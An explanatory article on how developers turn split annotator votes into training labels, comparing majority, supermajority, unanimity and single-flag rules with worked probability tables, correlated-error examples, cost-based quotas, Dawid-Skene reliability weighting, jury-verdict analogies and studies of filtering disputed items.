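# Majority, supermajority, unanimity and abstention as rules for disputed training labels

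## What has to be decided when annotators disagree?

In data annotation, people called annotators judge examples so that a machine-learning model can learn to make the same judgments. They may sort social media comments into toxic and harmless, decide whether a chatbot should refuse a request, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. The annotators who judge the same item form its panel. The developer has to turn their votes into a training target, which is what the model is trained to output for that item.

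Developers ask several people to label each item because any one of them may misread it or click the wrong button. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a paper about choosing whose votes a model should follow, describes how developers usually then record the majority's answer as the truth, drop the dissenting votes and train the model on the result. Readers of a dataset often cannot tell how its builders got from votes to labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the papers for which the question arose, 34% reported a majority vote, and 46% described their method unclearly or not at all.

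Annotators normally vote alone. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled chatbot responses as safe or unsafe without seeing one another's answers, and the majority label became the standard. *AbstentionBench* (2025) is an exception because its three annotators met to discuss every item on which they had disagreed.

### From votes to a training target

Suppose five annotators judge whether a comment is toxic, roughly meaning insulting or abusive. A quota is the number or share of votes a label needs before the developer adopts it. Under majority rule, a label needs more than half of the votes, here three of five. A supermajority rule sets the quota above half but below all of the votes, for example at four of five. A unanimity rule requires all five votes, though Klie and colleagues count unanimity as a form of supermajority voting. If no label reaches the quota, the vote is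 deadlocked and the item has no label. Under a single-flag rule, one vote is enough for "toxic", so "not toxic" needs all five.

All of these rules produce hard labels, which are training targets that name one answer. A soft label instead gives each answer a probability, usually its share of the votes. The table shows what each rule returns, with vote counts listing "toxic" first.

| Rule | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 | 2–3 | 1–4 | 0–5 |
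|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | toxic | toxic | toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| Four of five | toxic | toxic | no label | no label | not toxic | not toxic |
| Unanimity | toxic | no label | no label | no label | no label | not toxic |
| Single flag for "toxic" | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic | not toxic |
| Soft label (probability of "toxic") | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

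The rules also differ in whose vote is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the outcome if the other votes stayed the same. In a 4–1 split, the lone dissenter is pivotal under unanimity, because switching sides would end the deadlock and produce a label. Under majority rule, the dissenter's vote doesn't affect the outcome.

The choice of rule can greatly change how many examples receive a label. In *Toxic Language Detection in Social Media for Brazilian Portuguese*, Leite, Silva and colleagues (2020) had three annotators judge each of 21,000 tweets. The number of toxic tweets is 9,255 if one vote is enough, 4,424 if two are required, and 1,490 if all three are required. The researchers chose the one-vote rule because they thought a post that makes anyone uncomfortable should be flagged. They considered this rule risky for a system that removes posts automatically but useful for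 one that alerts human moderators.

Their strictest count treats every tweet without three toxic votes as non-toxic, so a single non-toxic vote is enough for that label. A rule requiring unanimity for both labels would label 1,490 tweets as toxic and 11,745, which nobody flagged, as non-toxic. It would leave the other 7,765 without a label. Its coverage, the share of items that receive a label, would be 63%. A developer therefore has to set a quota for each label and decide what happens to items that meet neither.

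Annotation projects also have to decide how to treat an even split. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten annotators judged each item, a label needed votes from more than half of them, and 5–5 splits counted as ties. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) used comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset and labelled a comment toxic if at least half of its annotators had done so, which made an even split toxic.

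The Jigsaw comments originally had soft labels, with each toxicity score giving the fraction of annotators who marked the comment as toxic. A cutoff of one half then turned the scores into something close to majority rule. A cutoff of 0.8 would require at least four in five annotators to mark a comment as toxic, and a cutoff just above zero would require only one annotator. Soft labels therefore postpone the choice of rule, at least for anyone who must eventually delete a comment or leave it up. How they affect the model during training is a separate question for experiments.

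Juries are a useful comparison because courts apply the same quotas to yes-or-no decisions, and researchers have measured the effects of changing the quota. The comparison is weakest on discussion, because jurors argue with one another before the final vote, while annotators usually never meet.

### How often annotators disagree

In a study from before ChatGPT, Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five annotators on a scale from 0 to 4. When they counted ratings of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time.

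If the 35.9% average is the share of annotator pairs that disagreed, between 60% and 90% of the comments had at least one dissenter. Five annotators form ten pairs, of which four disagree in a 4–1 vote and six in a 3–2 vote. A unanimity rule would have left every comment with a dissenter unlabeled.

Annotators seem to agree no more often in newer data for language models. Much of this data consists of preference judgments, in which annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two such datasets: MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after setting aside pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

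Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reexamined MultiPref, where two screened experts and two crowdworkers annotate each pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. With a panel of two, every disagreement is a tie, so a tie-breaking convention decides about half of the "expert" labels. Depending on which convention Jha applied, the experts and the crowdworkers named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of the pairs.

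Safety judgments vary more from task to task:

- In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators checked the same 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.
- In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three annotators labelled each item. Of 243 items, 165 had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 were tied. Unanimity would cover 68% of them and majority rule 95%.
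- In *AgentBoundary* (2026), annotators gave exactly the same score 91.5% of the time when they rated the risk of an AI agent's use of software tools, and 49.6% of the time when they rated its helpfulness. Where they did differ on risk, they nearly always differed by more than one step on a four-step scale.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because some are based on pairs of people and others on items, and a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. They do suggest that a developer who asks several people will routinely get split votes.

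### Mistakes, ambiguous items and differences of value

A 3–2 vote looks the same whatever caused the disagreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three sources of disagreement about safety labels, and the distinction applies well beyond safety.

Some votes are mistakes, made when an annotator misreads the item or does a different task from the one in the instructions. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of annotators who should label only a chatbot's response but label the whole exchange, including the user's request. The same person may also answer the same question differently at different times. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their preference judgments three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That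 is a small sample, but *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a 2025 finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. If each were that inconsistent, two people with identical tastes would disagree fairly often.

Other disagreements arise because the item or the instructions are ambiguous. A policy against "offensive language" leaves unclear how to label a slur that a teacher quotes in a lesson. *AURA-Eval* dropped eight of its 251 sampled items, four because the scenario contained no clear request from the user and four because more than one label was defensible. The framing of the question can also change how annotators vote. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which annotators were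 less likely to say that something broke a rule than to say that it had the features the rule describes.

Finally, annotators may understand the item and the instructions but disagree about what counts as harmful or good. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers some evidence from HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts and highlighted the words behind their choice. Among pairs of annotators who split between "hate" and "offensive", 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and the overlap was no smaller than among pairs who agreed. Carelessness explains this poorly, because the annotators seem to have relied on much the same words and drawn the line between the two labels in different places. An unclear definition of "hate" could produce the same pattern, though.

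Annotators of preference data often disagree because their tastes differ. Zhang and colleagues sorted samples of disagreements from two datasets by hand. Differing preferences about answer length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. A disagreement could have several causes.

The source of disagreement matters because the usual argument for majority rule assumes that annotators disagree because some of them make mistakes. If there is a correct answer, each annotator is more likely than not to find it, and their errors are independent, then the majority of a large panel will almost always be right. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, connect this argument to what voting theorists call epistemic voting, which aims to recover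 a truth that exists before anyone votes.

Suppose that 60% of the people from whom the developer draws annotators find a certain kind of joke toxic, 40% do not, and nobody is making a mistake. By majority vote, a random panel of five will call such a joke toxic 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Since there are no errors to correct, the extra votes only make it more certain that the model learns the larger group's view and nothing of the smaller group's.

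One can still defend majority rule here as a fair way to settle a dispute, but that is a different defence, and it depends on who got a vote. Fleisig and colleagues object that people are not equally well informed about every item and are not equally affected by the model's decisions. A higher quota does not answer this objection, because a 3–2 split then produces no label. The single-flag rule, by contrast, produces a label from one objection, which makes sense if one sincere objection should count but not if it was a stray click.

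Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training and quality control for mistakes, clearer wording for ambiguity, and deliberation about whose views to include where values differ. They concede that these categories overlap, because whoever clarifies an ambiguous policy often has to choose between values. A developer cannot identify the source of a disagreement from the votes alone and needs further evidence, such as repeated judgments, highlighted words or, as in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), records of how annotators read the answers they compare.

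### Who abstains: the annotator, the rule or the model

To abstain is to give no answer. The word covers three events that happen at different stages and have different effects.

An annotator abstains by skipping an item or answering "unsure". In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), speakers of 11 languages checked safety labels that the researchers supplied. They endorsed 273 of 300 "harmful" labels but only 196 of 300 "benign" ones; the remaining answers were objections, Unsure or Skip. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) warns against treating a real "no", an explicit "uncertain" and a blank from someone who hardly took part as the same answer. In the data it examines, much of the apparent disagreement came from one annotator who had left most items unlabelled.

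Because annotators can skip, the developer also has to decide in advance whether the quota is a share of the votes cast or of the whole panel. If two annotators vote "toxic", one votes "not toxic" and two skip, "toxic" has a majority of the votes cast but not of the panel. If four vote "toxic" and one skips, the vote is unanimous only if skips are ignored.

When the panel deadlocks, the aggregation rule abstains and assigns no label. Klie and colleagues describe two common ways to handle items without a majority label: discard them or ask another annotator, often an expert, to break the tie. If the developer discards them, the model learns nothing from them, not even that people dispute them.

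A trained model abstains when it declines to answer a user. *AbstentionBench* distinguishes full abstention, partial abstention and none. Deadlock among annotators does not by itself make a model abstain. Suppose a panel agrees unanimously on 63% of comments, and a developer trains an ordinary toxicity classifier only on those. The classifier will still label every comment it receives "toxic" or "not toxic", including the kind that would have split the panel 3–2, unless the developer also trains it to abstain or adds a rule for when it should.

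## How often is each rule wrong, and how often does it give no answer?

If an item has a correct label, the panel's vote can produce that label, a wrong one or a deadlock. The chance of each depends on the quota and on how the annotators make mistakes.

The usual starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, a group chooses between two answers by majority, and one answer is correct whatever the voters think. The theorem makes two assumptions:

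- Each voter has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is right gives no information about the others.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The votes are like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and over many tosses the share of correct ones settles near the coin's bias, which is above half. The arithmetic is the same as for the joke that 60% of people find toxic, and the theorem adds only the premise that the 60% are right. If each voter were right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters would be wrong about 98% of the time.

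### Errors and deadlocks at any quota

The same arithmetic works for quotas above a bare majority. Suppose that n annotators judge an item with two possible labels, that each is right with probability p, and that a label needs q votes, where q is more than half of n. The chance that k particular annotators are right and the other n − k are wrong is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) ways to choose those k annotators, so:

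P(correct label) = the sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from q to n

P(wrong label) = the sum of C(n, k) · (1 − p)ᵏ · pⁿ⁻ᵏ for k from q to n

P(deadlock) = 1 − P(correct label) − P(wrong label)

If five independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, all five are right on 0.8⁵ = 32.8% of items, and exactly four are right on 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 41.0%. A four-of-five rule therefore gives the correct label on 73.7% of items. It gives the wrong label on the 0.7% of items where at least four annotators err, and no answer on the other 25.6%.

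| Rule | Correct label | Wrong label | Deadlock | Wrong share of adopted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.7% | 25.6% | 0.9% |
| Unanimity | 32.8% | 0.03% | 67.2% | 0.1% |

As the quota rises, the developer loses more correct labels for each wrong one it removes. Moving from majority to four of five loses four correct labels for every wrong one removed. Moving from four of five to unanimity loses 64, because a 4–1 vote is right 64 times out of 65.

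The choice of quota matters even more with larger panels. The share of correct votes on a large panel settles near p, so a quota below p will nearly always produce the correct label and a quota above p will nearly always produce a deadlock. If annotators are right 80% of the time, a large panel that needs 70% agreement would label almost every item correctly, while one that needs 90% would deadlock on almost every item.

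### When annotators make the same mistake

Annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same item under the same instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that voters who don't influence one another can still share evidence, concepts and working conditions that push them the same way. If a comment quotes a slur to condemn it and the instructions don't mention quotation, several annotators may mark it as toxic for the same reason. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe a dataset in which annotators marked names in text. When a name was hard to recognise, several annotators tended to miss it, which made them appear to agree.

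Suppose, then, that 5% of items mislead all five annotators at once, and that on the other 95% they are independent and right 80% of the time as before. Out of 10,000 items, the rules now give these results:

| Rule | Correct labels | Wrong labels | No label | Wrong share of adopted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8,950 | 1,050 | 0 | 10.5% |
| Four of five | 7,004 | 564 | 2,432 | 7.5% |
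| Unanimity | 3,113 | 503 | 6,384 | 13.9% |

Unanimity, the strictest rule, now gives the least reliable labels. Majority rule adopts 550 wrong labels from independent errors and 500 from the misleading items. Unanimity removes nearly all of the 550 but none of the 500, since everyone agrees on those. It also discards more than 5,800 correct labels, so the 500 shared mistakes make up a larger share of the labels that remain.

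In this example, labels with a 4–1 vote are wrong only 1.5% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a 5–0 vote and 20% for a 3–2 vote. A single dissenting vote is reassuring because it shows that the item did not mislead the whole panel. The four-of-five rule does best because it adds the 4–1 labels to the 5–0 ones and leaves out the 3–2 ones.

A small share of misleading items is enough to change the ranking. With these annotators, unanimity has a higher wrong share than four of five once about 0.5% of items mislead everyone, and a higher one than majority rule at about 3%. This happens because the annotators are dependent, not because they are less accurate. The misleading items reduce each annotator's overall accuracy from 80% to 76%, but with five independent annotators at 76% accuracy, the wrong share would be 9.3% under majority rule and 0.3% under unanimity.

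The result depends on every annotator getting the misleading items wrong. If each annotator instead gets them wrong 90% of the time, some will dissent even on those items. The wrong share then becomes 10.5% under majority rule, 6.9% under four of five and 8.7% under unanimity. Unanimity is no longer the worst rule, but its wrong share is still far above the 0.1% that independent errors would give.

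Adding annotators doesn't eliminate errors. In the original example, even a very large panel voting by majority would be wrong on 5% of items. Under unanimity, a larger panel can increase the share of assigned labels that are wrong, from 10.6% with three annotators to 13.9% with five and 20.1% with seven, because each extra annotator causes more deadlocks on the good items and none on the misleading ones.

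Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in a model of police line-ups. They assumed that witnesses normally pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time, but that in a biased line-up they pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and it is lower with ten than with three. Gunn and colleagues use this result to defend a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, which acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

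The clearest measurements of how often shared mistakes occur come from AI models that developers use in place of human annotators. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven companies label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair in the whole set.

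Kohli summarises this dependence as an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. The panel of nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so it was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above 2.6.

In this experiment, the models labelled 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs unanimously, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Unanimity was still much more reliable than majority rule, which was wrong on 28% of the pairs. Many pairs were hard, and the models often split on those, so a unanimous vote indicated an easier pair. A developer who took these results at face value could sensibly choose unanimity despite its error rate.

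Human panels appear to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. In the example with 5% misleading items, the correlation is 0.17, just above this range. But these estimates probably overstate the annotators' independence, because the majority of 100 people defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make would count as correct.

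### The best quota when one error costs more

The calculations so far treat all wrong labels as equally bad. For safety labels they usually aren't, because a model that learns to help with a dangerous request may do much more damage than one that learns to refuse a harmless request. The number of "harmful" votes needed to label a request harmful should then depend on how bad each error is.

Let h be the share of items that are harmful. Suppose that each annotator independently flags a harmful item with probability s and a harmless one with a lower probability f. If k of the n annotators flag an item, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is harmful:

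odds = h/(1 − h) × (s/f)ᵏ × ((1 − s)/(1 − f))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each flag raises the odds and each missing flag lowers them. Now let M be the cost of missing a harmful item and F the cost of a false alarm. Calling the item harmful has the lower expected cost if the odds are greater than F/M. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives the best quota, which is the smallest whole number of flags that satisfies:

k > [ln(F/M) + ln((1 − h)/h) + n · ln((1 − f)/(1 − s))] / ln[s(1 − f)/(f(1 − s))]

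The quota should therefore fall as missed harm becomes more costly, and rise as harmful items become rarer.

For the five annotators from before, s is 0.8 and f is 0.2. If half of the items are harmful and both errors are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of three flags, which is majority rule. A threshold of two is best once a missed harm is more than 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of one is best once it is more than 64 times as bad. If only 10% of items are harmful, a missed harm must be at least 576 times as bad for the single-flag rule to be best. That rule is hard to justify here because these annotators raise so many false alarms that 67% of harmless items will get at least one flag.

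The case for a single flag is much stronger when annotators often miss harm but rarely see it where there is none. Suppose each annotator recognises a certain kind of coded threat only 40% of the time and flags just 1% of harmless items. A majority of five would catch 32% of the threats, whereas the single-flag rule would catch 92% and mislabel 4.9% of the harmless items. If 10% of items are threats, one flag is the best quota whenever a missed threat is between 1.7 and 110 times as bad as a false alarm. About a third of the items labelled harmful under that quota would still be harmless.

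This also explains the distinction Leite and colleagues drew between alerting moderators and deleting posts automatically. A false alarm wastes a few moments of a moderator's time when it only sends an alert, but it removes someone's legitimate post when deletion is automatic.

A quota of one suits only small panels, though. If 20 people with the same error rates judge an item and one flags it, the 19 missing flags outweigh the one flag, and the item is less likely to be a threat than it was before anyone voted. If missing a threat is as bad as a false alarm and 10% of items are threats, the best quota for that panel is three.

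The developer can also leave an item unlabelled, but that does harm too. A label is worth adopting only if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong label does, is less than the harm of having no label. This is the idea behind Chow's rule for models that abstain. Suppose five independent annotators are each 80% accurate, both labels are equally common, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Unanimity then makes sense only if a missing label does less than 1/65 as much harm as a wrong one. Majority rule is best if a missing label does more than a fifth as much harm as a wrong one.

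### Weighting votes by estimated reliability

A developer can weight votes by each annotator's accuracy instead of changing the quota. If annotators are independent and each is equally accurate on both labels, the best weight for a vote is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the annotator's accuracy. An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 80% of the time gets 1.39. One annotator with 95% accuracy should therefore outvote two with 80% accuracy, but not three.

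The difficulty is that developers rarely know who is reliable, since they are collecting votes precisely because they lack the correct labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, faced this problem with patient records and proposed a way to estimate the error rates and the true answers together. Applied to toxicity labels, the method works as follows:

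1. Make a first guess about each comment, typically from the vote shares. If four of five annotators call a comment toxic, treat it as 80% likely to be toxic.
2. Using these guesses as if they were true, estimate how often each annotator votes "toxic" on toxic comments and how often on non-toxic ones. Estimate the overall share of toxic comments as well.
3. Use these error rates to update the probability for each comment. Votes from annotators who seem reliable now count for more.
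4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example of step 3 in which the majority loses. In terms of toxicity, two annotators vote "toxic" and a third votes "not toxic". The method multiplies the overall share of each label by the chance that each annotator would have voted as they did:

| | If the comment is toxic | If it is not toxic |
|---|---|---|
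| Share of all comments | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First annotator votes "toxic" | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Second annotator votes "toxic" | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Third annotator votes "not toxic" | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Dividing each product by their sum gives an 11% probability that the comment is toxic and an 89% probability that it is not. This is partly because toxic comments are rare, but even if half of all comments were toxic, the lone dissenter's label would still have a 66% probability of being correct. The first two annotators often call harmless comments toxic, so their votes are weak evidence of toxicity.

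The method estimates separate error rates for each label, so it can correct for bias as well as carelessness. An annotator who calls too many comments toxic still provides useful information, especially when they vote "not toxic". The method gives no weight to an annotator who votes "toxic" equally often whatever the comment says, because those votes contain no information about the comment.

The procedure calls for caution, mainly for two reasons. First, it can settle on estimates that are not the best available. *Spectral Methods Meet EM* (Yuchen Zhang, Xi Chen and colleagues, 2016) points out that this makes its performance hard to guarantee, and proposes a better initial guess. Second, the method assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. If several people make the same mistake, it treats their agreement as a sign of reliability and may give less weight to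 the one person who was right.

Kohli's panel of language models illustrates the second problem. On the 1,000 sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time and a majority vote 72.0%. The method did slightly better than majority on another dataset (89.5% against 88.7%) and no better on a set of preference judgments. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels for some items, made almost no difference.

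Agreement with the majority can be a poor guide to accuracy in other settings too. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (De-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026), 11 language models sorted news stories by topic. The most accurate model matched the human labels 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the majority vote, but it ranked second to last in agreement with the majority. Weighting the models by agreement would have given the most accurate one less influence than most of the others.

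Weighting is therefore most useful when annotators differ in skill or bias and their mistakes are mostly independent. To detect a mistake that the whole panel shares, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a sample of items that experts have checked carefully.

### Wrongful convictions, wrongful acquittals and hung juries

Criminal courts face the same choice, and some of their mistakes are also worse than others. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2020), in *Accuracy of Verdicts under Different Jury Sizes and Voting Rules*, model how jury size and quota together affect the result. In their model, some jurors perceive the evidence against a defendant as a little stronger than it is, and others as a little weaker. A juror votes to convict if the evidence seems to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Jurors therefore disagree only when the evidence is close to that threshold.

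Guerra and colleagues look for the combination of jury size and quota that minimises the total expected loss:

loss = P(wrongful conviction) × its cost + P(wrongful acquittal) × its cost + P(hung jury) × its cost

They find that larger unanimous juries make fewer wrong decisions but also fewer correct ones, because more of them hang. Raising the quota for a jury of a given size has the same two effects, as it does for the five annotators.

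In a numerical example in the 2019 working version of the paper, Guerra and colleagues assume that 80% of defendants are guilty and compare juries of up to 12 members under quotas from half to all of the votes. Wrongful convictions never exceed about 0.05% of trials, wrongful acquittals range from roughly 4.5% to 7.5%, and hung juries reach almost 10%. Relaxing unanimity slightly in a jury of 12 prevents many hung juries and adds few errors, while making a unanimous jury smaller prevents fewer hung juries and adds more errors. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend either large juries that need not be unanimous or small ones that must be, and advise against small juries with low quotas.

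This recommendation depends heavily on what counts as success. Guerra and colleagues define the probability of an accurate verdict as one minus the probabilities of a wrong verdict and a hung jury, so a hung jury counts as much against a rule as convicting an innocent person. Lower quotas look accurate mainly because they produce more verdicts. In the working version's example, unanimity is the best rule at every jury size if the only aim is to avoid wrong verdicts.

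The published proof that lowering the quota works better than shrinking the jury covers only the case in which jurors are equally likely to overrate and underrate the evidence. It also uses the probability that exactly the required number of jurors lean towards a verdict, although more jurors than that can also meet a real quota. The working version uses the probability that at least the required number do.

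Jurors can make shared mistakes in this model too. If the evidence against a guilty person is weak enough, every juror votes to acquit, and no quota can prevent the error. The model otherwise assumes that jurors judge independently and vote the same way under every rule, which voting experiments call into question.

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 18th century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Suppose this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and that a jury must either convict or acquit. If half of all defendants are guilty and 12 independent jurors are each right 80% of the time, the cost formula above gives a best quota of seven votes to convict. If the jurors are right only 60% of the time, the best quota is nine. With the more accurate jurors, requiring all 12 votes would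 make sense only if a wrongful conviction were more than a million times as bad. Anyone who defends unanimity for its accuracy therefore has to argue that real jurors are much less reliable than this, or that unanimity improves the discussion before the vote.

The second argument has some theoretical support. In *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated juries of 12 in which each juror started with 15 of the 100 reasons relevant to a case. At each step, a randomly chosen juror shared one reason with the others. The researchers recorded the verdict when more than half of the jurors first agreed, when at least 80% did and when all did. Unanimous verdicts were the most accurate because the jurors heard more of the evidence before reaching them. Hung juries almost never occurred, since the simulated jurors kept listening and changing their minds for as long as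 necessary, so the simulation understates how often stubborn people would fail to reach unanimity. The benefit also depends on discussion, because when annotators vote alone, a higher quota only changes which of their existing votes become labels.

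## What do dataset builders do with split votes, and how does it affect the model?

Majority voting is the most common way to combine labels, according to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), but dataset builders also use other methods. Klie and colleagues reviewed text datasets up to November 2022. In 14% of the papers that had to combine several labels, a skilled annotator, often an expert, inspected the items and chose the final labels. In 8%, the builders took a majority vote and sent ties to extra annotators or experts. Only two papers used Dawid and Skene's method. Among all papers with human annotators, 9% dropped items on which the annotators agreed too little.

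Dataset builders require anything from a single vote to full agreement before they accept a label. Leite and colleagues labelled a tweet toxic if at least one annotator did. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Urdu, kept a question only if its annotators agreed on the answer. This rule removed 1,611 of 17,565 questions, and another 1,495 were removed for other reasons, such as garbled text from scanning.

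Letting an expert decide may change fewer labels than expected. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, examined a dataset of 20,000 social media posts with three annotators per post and an expert's final label. The majority and the expert agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a post was sexist, and 84.4% of the time on which of 11 kinds of sexism it contained.

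### Filters that discard suspect labels

Researchers were measuring how such rules affect a trained model well before today's language models. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, used classifiers as the voters. Every item already had a label, and three learning algorithms voted on whether to discard it:

1. Divide the training data into four parts. Train each algorithm on three parts and let it predict the labels in the fourth, until every item has three predictions.
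2. Count each prediction that differs from the item's label as a vote to discard the item.
3. Under the majority filter, discard items with at least two such votes. Under the consensus filter, discard only those with three.
4. Train the final classifier on the remaining items.

The consensus filter discards an item only when every voter agrees to discard it, so it removes less data than the majority filter. A unanimity rule for human labels removes more data than a majority rule, because a single dissenter is enough to remove an item.

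In one experiment, Brodley and Friedl corrupted 14% of the training labels in a set of satellite measurements of land cover, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.3% to 76.5%. Filtering the labels raised accuracy to 82.8% with the consensus filter and 85.0% with the majority filter. The majority filter discarded 20% of the correctly labelled items and missed 18% of the corrupted ones, while the consensus filter discarded 7% and missed 42%. Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping bad labels usually did more harm than losing good ones. They recommended the majority filter when data is plentiful and the consensus filter when it is scarce.

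These conditions favoured a filter, since the researchers had added the errors at random. In their data on Australian bushfires, each day had a severity score from 1 for no fire to 8 for the most severe. Before the researchers added any errors, the majority filter discarded all but 49 of the 972 days with a fire, while it kept 84% of the days without one. Filtering raised a decision tree's accuracy from 62.0% to 70.6%, but it did so by removing nearly everything the tree needed to learn about fires. About 72% of the days had no fire, so a classifier that always predicted "no fire" would have done just as well.

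### Training on unanimous items only

Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, tested a unanimity filter on human votes. They trained the same language model on different selections from 11,021 Turkish tweets, each labelled by three annotators. Annotators could choose several categories for one tweet, so votes sometimes tied. The table gives results for the simplest task, deciding whether a tweet is hateful. Scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and counts both classes equally (100 is perfect).

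| Training data | Score on unanimous test tweets | Score on all test tweets with a clear majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| Tweets with a clear majority | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| All tweets, ties count as not hateful | 90.6 | 82.2 |
| All tweets, ties count as hateful | 83.5 | 83.6 |

The unanimity filter scored three points higher than majority labels on unanimous tweets but ten points lower on the wider test set, so a developer who tested only on unanimous tweets would conclude that the filter was better. Counting ties as hateful, which comes close to a single-flag rule, lowered the score by seven points on the unanimous tweets and raised it little on the others.

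The ten-point loss probably overstates the harm of filtering. The wider test set uses majority labels as its correct answers, which favours a model that learned from majority labels. The filter also changed the balance of the training data, because annotators agreed most easily on tweets without hate speech.

In a second experiment, Dehghan and colleagues used annotators' ratings of how hateful each tweet was, from 0 to 10, and counted a tweet as agreed if its ratings were all zero or all above zero. Here, a model trained only on agreed tweets scored 77.9 on the full test set, only slightly below the 78.4 of a model trained on all the tweets. Filtering the test set still made a large difference, raising the first model's score to 89.6.

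Studies of other tasks suggest that a mild filter may help a little and that a strict one usually does not:

- In *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021), seven annotators classified images of tissue. Leaving out the images with a 4–3 vote worked slightly better than training on everything, but training only on the easiest images did not match it.
- *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) sorted offensive-language data into clear, mildly ambiguous and ambiguous items by how far annotators agreed. Adding mildly ambiguous items to the clear ones raised the F1 score on the most ambiguous test items from 0.552 to 0.574. This mixture did better on those items than training on equally ambiguous ones.
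- *HPSCAN* (2023), which trained a model to group points in scatterplots as people do, got worse results as it raised the required level of agreement. Less training data remained at each step.

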